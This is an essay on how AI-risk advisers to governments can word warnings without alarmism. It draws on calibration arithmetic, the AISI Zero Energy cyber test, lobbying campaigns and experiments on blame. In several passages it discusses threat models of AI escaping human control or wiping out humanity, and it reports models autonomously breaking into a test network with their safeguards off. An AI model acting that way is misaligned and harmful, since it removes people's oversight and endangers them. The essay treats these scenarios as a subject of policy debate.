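# Avoiding alarmism to keep credibility when advising governments on AI risk

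## What the norm asks of advisers, and the argument for it

People who advise governments on artificial intelligence disagree about how strongly to word their warnings. Many think an adviser should claim no more danger than the evidence supports, because an official who catches one exaggeration will discount whatever that adviser says next. This norm most constrains the gravest claims, especially that advanced AI could kill everyone (extinction risk) or permanently escape human control. The wider term "existential risk" covers both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI, which all campaign to stop or pause the most advanced AI development, oppose this restraint because they think hedged advice hides the danger from the people who could act on it.

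Alarmism means stating a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the speaker's evidence supports. Calibration means matching stated confidence to how often such claims turn out true. For example, when a calibrated adviser gives many events a 5% chance each, about one in twenty of them happens. A frightening statement is therefore not alarmist if the evidence supports it, and an adviser can also be badly calibrated by being too reassuring.

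### Who advises, and why the record matters

Officials get technical advice on AI from think tanks such as RAND, university centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, campaign groups, and AI companies. Some governments also employ their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines leading models before and after release.

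Officials can rarely check what an adviser tells them about AI risk. Repeating one of AISI's tests would take an unreleased model, a purpose-built computer network and a specialist team, and nobody can yet check a claim about 2035. But a legislator's aide can look up what the adviser claimed two years ago and see how accurate it was. Credibility here means an official's willingness to rely on the adviser's next claim without checking it, and it rests mostly on that record.

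An official can also look up an adviser's interests, if the adviser has disclosed them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a prominent 2024 article urging a high standard of evidence for AI rules had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies.

### Gravity, confidence and tone

People who complain about alarmism conflate the severity of the harm a speaker describes, the speaker's confidence that it will happen, and the speaker's tone. These can easily vary independently. An adviser who calmly says "There is perhaps a 2% chance that this technology kills everyone" is describing the gravest possible harm with low confidence. An adviser who shrilly predicts that chatbots are certain to annoy customers is describing a minor harm with high confidence.

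Calibration is about how confidently an adviser states a risk, and it gives no reason to leave extinction out of a briefing. Replacing "could kill everyone" with "could pose challenges to society" changes which harm the adviser is describing without making the claim better calibrated. Tone is a separate choice, and Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a timid delivery is itself harmful.

British security officials already write this way, giving separate claims about AI separate levels of confidence. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, judges AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

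### One finding in three wordings

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test to date. The test network, called Zero Energy, imitates the systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no weak routes planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

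The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, and it repeats this in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network ran automated protection, but no security team was monitoring it or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations depend on, and that the models had one narrow goal.

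An alarmist version might read, "AI can now hack any company in five hours for $50." Each part distorts something real. The five hours and the $50 come from the single fastest run, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. "Any company" generalizes from one small, unwatched network, and "now" leaves out the safeguards on the public version. Some press coverage added a further distortion by comparing the model's five hours with five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those five months building the network, so the comparison is between building a test and passing it. A minister who repeats the sentence in public can expect a correction from the first security engineer who hears it, and will remember which adviser supplied it.

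An over-hedged version might read, "In an artificial exercise with protections removed, some AI models completed a security task. The results do not reflect public use, and it is too early to draw conclusions." Everything before the final clause is accurate, but it would not tell an official that the models succeeded every time, that nobody had left them a way in, or that a model released in July had failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The final clause is also a confident claim, and it is wrong. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded straight away, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

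A calibrated version is barely longer than either:

> Two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, without human help. Their safeguards were off, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. We can't tell from the test whether they would get past an alert security team. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

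The last sentence belongs there because AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Some caveats increase concern. According to Thesis9, AISI also said it had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. A well-calibrated forecaster errs in both directions, so repeated upward revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts were too low.

### Two submissions from 2023

A test result is easier to word than a claim about a future system, because the test has already happened. In the autumn of 2023, two organisations wrote to US officials about systems that did not yet exist.

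Larsen (2023), then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, addressed the National AI Advisory Committee on 18 October. He saw a "significant chance" that AI would pose significant threats to national security within three to ten years. He was careful about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, saying that the date was still debated and that past predictions had been both too early and too late, and concluding only that nobody should feel sure such systems were a long way off. He wrote of catastrophe and of "rogue" systems causing large-scale harm, but never used the word "extinction".

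In his 29 November statement to a Senate forum, MIRI chief executive Bourgon (2023) said that human extinction is the "most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making such systems' goals match people's goals.

Larsen's text cannot be neatly classed as calibrated and Bourgon's as alarmist. Bourgon's tone is as level as Larsen's, and he also hedged on dates, calling technical forecasting "notoriously difficult". He wrote that present-day systems pose no existential threat, and that MIRI still hoped alignment could in principle be solved, given a large research effort that might take generations. Despite their hedging about timelines, the two men asked for much the same far-reaching measures: a federal office to license the most advanced AI, power to halt dangerous projects, tighter export controls on chips, an international agreement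 not to build smarter-than-human AI until it is safe, and a registry of advanced chips recording location, ownership, use and cluster size.

The real differences are in the severity of the harm and the confidence attached to it. Bourgon's wording on confidence is inconsistent. He writes in one heading that a loss-of-control scenario "will result" from building such AI with current understanding, but in the body he calls it the "likely" outcome. "Will" means close to 100%, while the "most likely outcome" could have a 45% chance if the alternatives are each less likely. Larsen's "significant chance" is vaguer than either, since one reader will take it as 5% and another as 40%, and no later event could show that he had been overconfident.

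Whether Bourgon overclaimed depends on his evidence. He cited the judgement of MIRI's researchers, developers' inability to explain how their own systems work inside, over a decade of alignment research without a solution, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. This evidence is a good reason to worry, but other researchers dispute whether it justifies saying "most likely", and an official reading the statement had no way to settle that dispute.

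### The cost of being early

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, gave a reason in 2023 for the kind of care Larsen took over dates. That spring, prominent scientists and company heads had publicly endorsed warnings of extinction, and political leaders had begun to respond. Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that this success had come too soon. He guessed that AI capable of posing an existential threat was more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty, though he could not rule out something sooner. Meanwhile, lay colleagues were getting the impression from the media that it was close.

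In Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario, politicians stake their reputations on the warnings of 2023, but by 2028 nothing like extinction has happened. People have seen AI's benefits, along with the everyday harms that a different group of critics had stressed all along, and the earlier alarm starts to look silly. When dangerous systems do approach and advisers most need a hearing, officials remember how foolish their predecessors looked. This is crying wolf in the modern sense of losing credibility through warnings that do not come true, whether or not they were reasonable when made. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not conclude that people should have kept quiet, and he granted that such early attention might prove necessary. He wanted advisers to say openly that the date is unknown and quite likely more than a decade away, and to explain why the work has to start now anyway.

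Readers quickly objected. One argued that even if transformative AI is decades away, AI in 2033 will be doing impressive things and will clearly be on course to do more, so few people will think the warnings of 2023 were absurd. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and rated it plausible to likely. Another reader doubted it, arguing that if AI systems are impressive and useful and haven't caused large-scale harm, the technology will look safe and the people who warned against it will look like obstacles.

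Both have a point, but they make different predictions. The first is that AI will keep looking important, and three years later the Zero Energy result is one of many signs that it has. The second is that AI's importance will not protect the people who gave warnings. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Trump administration officials said those warnings had been disproved.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, which MIT Technology Review published in December 2025, that aggressive forecasts by some safety advocates were setting up a cry-wolf moment for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, fails to arrive in 2027. She thought it would be unfair to dismiss someone who had given that date only a modest chance, but she still expected a loss of credibility, including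 for people who had never forecast AGI so soon. If she is right, an adviser's own care only partly protects their credibility, because other people's bold forecasts can damage it too.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, fears that officials will believe the alarm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he describes how Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, clashed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who would not let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus suggests that Hegseth pressed so hard "perhaps in part" because people in Washington had kept telling the government that this technology was a turning point in history. That is a guess about one man's motives, but it identifies a risk that the cry-wolf argument omits, which is that a government convinced that AI is enormously powerful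 may want it more.

### What false alarms cost

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner were both predicting how listeners would react. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasts, asks how listeners should react, and her answer argues against a crude version of the norm. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who openly worried about something that turned out fine. No one who warns honestly about risks could always avoid that accusation.

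She compares costs. Let *L* be the cost of a disaster, *C* the cost of a warning and the precautions that follow, and *p* the chance of the disaster. If the warning would prevent the disaster, it is worth giving whenever *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. When the disaster costs 100 times as much as the warning, the threshold is 1%. A lookout who warns at that threshold will raise about 99 false alarms for each real wolf, and every alarm will have been justified. The threshold is higher if warnings work only some of the time. If officials heed one in four, it rises to 4%.

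Problems arise when a warning demands much less of the adviser than of the minister. The adviser only has to write a memo, but the minister may have to pass a new law, fight an industry and use a year of parliamentary time. Suppose acting would do a tenth as much harm as the disaster. She should then act only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the adviser thinks it is 5%, he is right to warn her and she is right to wait, provided he tells her the figure. If he says only that the danger is serious, she may act, see no disaster, and feel misled.

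The number also changes how she should read his record. Suppose an adviser gives ten warnings about unrelated dangers, each with the correct probability. The chance that all ten come to nothing is (1 − *p*)¹⁰:

| Stated chance of each danger | Chance that none of the ten happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

If an honest adviser warns of ten events and gives each a 5% chance, it is more likely than not that none of them will happen. If the adviser had given each a 50% chance, ten misses in a row would be close to proof of exaggeration. An official who heard only "serious risk" cannot tell which kind of adviser she has. Grace proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them. Some experimental evidence also suggests that forecasters who state a likelihood are blamed less when the event does not occur.

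The table makes AI advisers look better than it should because it assumes their warnings are about unrelated dangers, which is seldom true. Ten predictions that all depend on AGI arriving by 2027 will mostly fail together if it does not, and should count as closer to one miss than ten. Likewise, ten successes that all follow from one lucky assumption would earn little extra trust.

### Whether anyone can calibrate such a number

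All of this assumes that a figure such as 5% means something when the event is human extinction. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents using millions of past cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid strikes from physics and from craters. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases and no agreed theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

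The arithmetic of track records partly supports them. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of each of several independent events at 5%, and the true figure is either 5% or 0.5%. The chance that none of the first ten events happens is 60% if he is right and 95% if he is exaggerating tenfold, so such a run is only weak evidence of exaggeration. It would take about 65 events in a row failing to happen before the evidence favoured the lower figure by twenty to one. No one will ever collect 65 independent forecasts of extinction, and if one came true there would be no survivors to record it.

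Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in August 2024 in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenario planning and qualitative forecasts. Tracking accuracy works well for near-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given month, because they come up often and resolve quickly. It is much less clear that someone who forecasts these well can also forecast the risk of extinction. Still, advisers who refuse to give a number are also judging how likely something is, as Larsen does with "significant chance", but in a form nobody can inspect.

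Casper and colleagues reject the inference from "the numbers are unreliable" to "wait for better evidence", which they find in Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, among other places. They do not defend the probabilities themselves. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. They add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. However, their precedents are all dangers that turned out to be real, and someone could compile an opposing list of scares that came to nothing.

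Being unable to estimate the risk is not by itself a reason for or against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions partly because they expect them to increase the risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it, such as registering models, documenting computing power and reporting incidents. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to delay the first kind, but it is a reason to hurry the second, which imposes little burden and produces the missing information. The requests that Larsen and Bourgon made in 2023 include both kinds. A registry of advanced chips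 is a small enough burden that a very small chance of catastrophe would justify it, so an adviser can argue for one without settling what the chance is. An international ban on smarter-than-human AI is a far greater burden and needs a higher probability to justify it, so an official considering one has to ask for a probability estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply.

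## The case for plainer warnings, and reports from meetings with lawmakers

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, believes that many advisers who fear the worst are hiding those fears from the officials they advise. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people in AI policy to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". The piece also promotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was then on pre-order, and ends by asking readers to buy it.

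### How hedging could backfire

Soares argues that listeners copy a speaker's unease, so an adviser who seems ashamed to bring up extinction teaches the official to treat it as shameful. He thinks the shame is misplaced anyway, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field have voiced the same fear. He suspects that many advisers mistake their own discomfort for a sign that officials would react badly, and so never find out whether they would.

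Soares thinks mild requests make the problem worse. Suppose an adviser tells a senator that AI may kill everyone, then asks for annual reports from AI companies. The senator may suspect that the adviser doesn't believe the warning or is using it as cover for something else. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," Soares writes. But an adviser can make a mild request in good faith. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can sincerely want only reports, and someone who puts it at 50% may start with reports because the legislature won't pass anything stronger. Either can ease the suspicion by explaining the choice.

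Soares also thinks lawmakers are often more worried than their advisers assume. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried AI might improve itself until it became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything, and then wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

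One dinner is weak evidence, but there are other signs of private worry. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min, reports that a House subcommittee's roundtable that April "took a turn toward the existential". Members also raised more ordinary worries, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots.

Soares argues that an adviser who privately dreads superintelligence but spends this year's meetings on AI-assisted bioweapons may have to come back next year and say that everyone is on track to die. He expects this to exasperate the official. If he is right, officials can lose trust in an adviser for understating a danger as well as for exaggerating it.

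### Plain content, polite tone

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem. He doesn't mean being rude or sounding certain, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. An adviser can explain to a senator how she sees the evidence, tell him he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him on other things in the meantime.

Soares approves of the sentence "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He rejects "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk" when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. If the speaker thinks disaster is unlikely, that sentence is honest and well calibrated, and Soares has no complaint about it. The approved sentence is also hedged, since "on my model" makes clear that the claim depends on the speaker's own reasoning. A reader noticed that all his approved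 sentences use "I", while in the rejected ones the speaker tends to tell listeners what they should think.

Soares proposes sincerity as the rule, but sincerity doesn't guarantee calibration. Someone can sincerely believe a risk is 90% when the evidence supports 10%. Bourgon's "most likely outcome" claim in 2023 easily passes Soares's test, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

### The evidence from the book

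Soares's main evidence is the reception of the book, which is as blunt as its title. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People to whom they had a slight connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also responded well.

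He describes how this evidence was filtered. Cold emails to very famous people got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of every approach but lost track.

The results are weakest for lawmakers, who matter most here. Five out of seven is a good result among security professionals, who are hard to impress, but they don't vote on AI bills. At the time of writing, no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public. That fits both Soares's view that politicians are ready to hear the warning and the view that repeating it in public would still do them some harm.

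### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares and a friend have argued over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered developers of the largest AI models. Soares describes it as more or less requiring annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers to be able to shut those models down. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Soares had advised the bill's drafters to name the threat of extinction and write rules strict enough to address it. The friend, who was one of the drafters, took the veto as evidence that this advice was dead wrong. In the friend's view, the bill was slightly too controversial, and watering it down a little more might have saved it.

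Soares drew the opposite lesson from national politicians' objections to AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought they saw AI as a normal young industry under attack from regulators, because nobody had made them understand that the issue was extinction.

The veto can't settle the argument because it is consistent with both explanations. The bill may have failed because it was too controversial, or because it was too mild to attract people who might have supported a blunter one. Testing this would have required putting a blunter or milder bill before the same governor at the same time. Soares concedes that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

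In September 2025 Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This supports the friend's view that a weaker bill could pass, although a year of AI progress had changed the politics by then.

It counts less against Soares, because he may never have disagreed about that. He later recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public understanding, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. He thinks SB 1047 left people with the false idea that annual reports could largely deal with the danger. One commenter replied that the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and asked which of its opponents would have supported it if it had been stronger. The friend and the commenter were mainly concerned with what the bill would do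 as law, while Soares was mainly concerned with how it would affect public understanding.

Soares's friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme. But the friend added that although blunt talk worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

### Meetings in Washington and Westminster

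In May and June 2023, the adviser Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff and raised the risk of extinction. He writes in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Wasil, 2023) that he had half expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction and was surprised by how open-minded they were. He warns that such meetings are hard to judge, because staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that he wasted their time.

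Wasil's meetings were a weak test of bluntness. He was open about loss of control and superintelligence, but he usually included them in a longer list of threats without emphasising them. His experience suggests that an adviser could mention extinction in 2023 without being turned away, which is a weaker claim than Soares's. He later came to think that advisers should put more emphasis on sudden jumps in AI capability.

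ControlAI's British campaign is closer to a test, because its staff ask lawmakers to sign something. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings that García Martínez held for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot.

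When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One in three of the lawmakers briefed then backed the statement. This is the clearest result in any of these accounts, and it shows that people who worked in Parliament misjudged how their colleagues would react.

The campaign grew quickly. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers it up to February 2026. The later figures below come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

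| Campaign and period | Briefings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| UK, late 2024 to May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers | 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| UK, to February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | Over 100 |
| UK, to May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |
| US, about nine months to May 2026 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at over 90 offices | No figure given |

ControlAI says on its page *Superintelligent AI* that it has now briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany, and has over 30 supporters in Canada.

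By May 2026, about 48.5% of the British lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it had gone on to sign. Momentum probably explains part of the rise from a third to nearly a half. García Martínez says that the first supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. She also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. Lawmakers who signed in 2026 were therefore responding to much more than ControlAI's wording.

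### Borrowed authority

Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, says its staff inform lawmakers "without mincing words", but the group's British statement is more careful than that suggests. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Signatories therefore endorse only a true report of what experts said about extinction. The statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

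ControlAI first warned lawmakers of extinction while making a fairly modest request. Soares calls this combination fishy, but it worked. ControlAI began asking for a ban on superintelligence once lawmakers knew the subject better.

García Martínez writes that she starts with the experts because, as a policy adviser, she lacks the authority to make a convincing case for extinction risk alone. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker asks how, and she has to prove it. Instead, she hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets the lawmaker read the names of the signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers object that company heads are hyping their product to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some former employees risked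 millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

This protects her credibility in the way advocates of calibration recommend, because an official can quickly check whether Hinton signed a statement. She also advises telling lawmakers how certain you are of each claim and admitting when a subject is outside your expertise, because in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect". Cautious advisers would agree with all of this.

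The 2023 statement she relies on gives no probability, so a scientist who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside one who put it at 90%. It supports the claim that the risk deserves a government's attention, but not ControlAI's stronger claim that superintelligence can't be developed safely. Several of the signatories run companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

### What the signatures leave open

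The lawmakers who agreed to a briefing were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails. lgonza estimates that the 125 supporters make up only about 9% of all parliamentarians in Britain's national and devolved legislatures. Nobody knows how many of the others heard about the campaign and thought less of it.

Lawmakers' politeness is less of a problem for ControlAI's evidence than it was for Wasil's. Like Wasil, García Martínez discounts compliments because they may only be polite, and instead counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events. Signing is a bigger commitment for a politician than giving a compliment, but a signature only records agreement on one day. It doesn't show whether the lawmaker will trust the adviser's next claim.

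The most important limitation is that no one briefed a similar group of lawmakers in milder language, so we can't tell whether a statement about "serious risks" would have drawn more or less support. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast for its size. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But the campaigns differed in cause, decade and staffing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blunt wording. Experiments on public messages can isolate it, but most of them test ordinary voters rather than lawmakers.

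Support from lawmakers also doesn't mean that a law will pass. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the bill, and that the government refused. The letter appeared in the same week that warnings by Anthropic staff alarmed Congress (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), so the news may have helped win signatures. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the US, a proposal from the Office of Sen. Sanders, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new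 regulator is running.

ControlAI has mostly persuaded backbenchers, while ministers decide what the government will support. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Objections from people who share the worry

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in a comment on Soares's post that advisers shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but objected to the advice to treat the danger as obvious. He argued that an official who finds the claim strange will wonder whether the adviser is an ideologue or thinks she is an idiot. She will also find it harder to say, "Actually, that's not obvious. Why do you think that?" He recommended stating the concern plainly while making clear which parts are contentious. For example, he finds it easier to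 persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their things.

Soares largely accepted this and said he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He was criticizing advisers who, when an official asks how bad things look, waver between 25% and 90% and convey only confusion. He thought they should first say that the race to build superintelligence is reckless and ought to stop, since both figures imply this. Another commenter, arguing from the 25% end, said he couldn't honestly say that, because some ways of stopping might make matters much worse. He compared it to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. The message therefore depends partly on the probabilities, even though it was meant to avoid the dispute over them.

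Readers in the same thread caught an overclaim by Soares. He had written that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance of danger was really small. One reader named a well-known sceptic who had put it at about 1%, and another said that the claim was wrong and that the argument didn't need it. Soares replied that he had written "most anyone", which allowed for exceptions. The overclaim did little harm to his credibility among people who knew him, but an official meeting him for the first time might have been less forgiving.

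PauseAI campaigns publicly for an international treaty that would halt training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Its volunteers hold protests and lobby their representatives.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this approach will damage the cause. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that movements need fixed demands, while good AI policy keeps changing. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but there is no such visible measure of extinction risk. He expects a movement without one to drift towards more popular grievances, such as lost jobs or dislike of technology companies.

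Leicht also fears that organised campaigns could damage the credibility of the public and of moderate groups. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks senators took public opposition seriously because it looked spontaneous. If they learn that campaign groups organised the next wave of calls, they may discount real public concern too. Moderate groups can benefit from the presence of radical ones, but only when officials can tell them apart, which is difficult when they share funders.

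The point about changing demands is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which is simple and needn't be revised with every new model. The worry about manufactured support is harder to dismiss. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials, but an official may take that number as a sign of public alarm or just of software that makes sending messages easy. lgonza and the co-author estimate that over 10,000 emails in Britain directly produced only five to ten signatures.

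Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that advisers offer officials who aren't interested in AI safety proposals that also serve their existing priorities. Her example in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, published by Transformer, is using AI to develop vaccines, which would appeal to a government that wants growth and would also help against engineered diseases. She insists that the other benefit be real and that advisers not push safety policies through under false pretences. She also wants them to keep making the case for AI safety and to have stronger policies ready for when interest returns.

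Whittlestone and Soares both reject deception, but they would probably disagree about what an adviser can leave out. Suppose an adviser worries most about superintelligence but recommends vaccine research to a minister who cares about growth. Whittlestone's test is whether the research would deliver that growth. Soares would want the adviser to mention superintelligence too, because a minister who learns of that fear later may wonder what else the adviser left out.

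## Experiments and surveys on blame, trust and wording

ControlAI's campaign had no comparison group, but experiments can include one. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people keep quiet about unlikely but enormous dangers. It is a working paper that Caviola still listed under the same title in May 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

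### Why people hesitate to warn

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions. If it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

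On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. Average willingness in public was still above the midpoint of 4, so the prospect of blame made people more hesitant but did not silence most of them.

The warning was well worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, so the $10 billion vaccine costs $100,000 per expected life saved. But there is a 95% chance that the virus never comes, in which case the adviser will seem to have wasted the money.

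A further study tested whether the low probability itself put people off. The researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm. In one version the storm was only 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and in the other it was 99% likely but would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). Extinction warnings from someone who puts the risk at 1% or 2% also combine a low probability with a very large number of deaths.

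Elected officials and AI researchers reacted similarly. In the third study, 498 elected local policymakers in the US imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely. Their average answers on a five-point scale were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, so higher numbers must mean a stronger preference for signing the article. If so, the average policymaker leaned towards signing in both cases, and the difference was only about a quarter of a point.

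In the fourth study, 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences considered warning society and the government about AI. They feared criticism more for raising an unlikely but severe risk than for raising a likely, moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), even though the researchers had described the two as equally important to prepare for. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace writes that people in AI safety who see real risks are probably also scared to voice them, in case they use up the credibility the movement will need for the next danger.

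### Outcome bias, and what stating the odds can do

That fear has some basis in outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Suppose a bet on a die roll pays $10 if the die lands on four and loses $1 otherwise. Taking the bet is the right decision because it gains about 83 cents a roll on average, but five times out of six the player loses and the decision looks bad.

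Caviola and colleagues found that people judged a warning less justified when the danger did not occur. In their eighth study, judges and lawyers did this too, even though legal training teaches people to ask what someone could reasonably have known at the time. There is little reason to expect ministers to do better.

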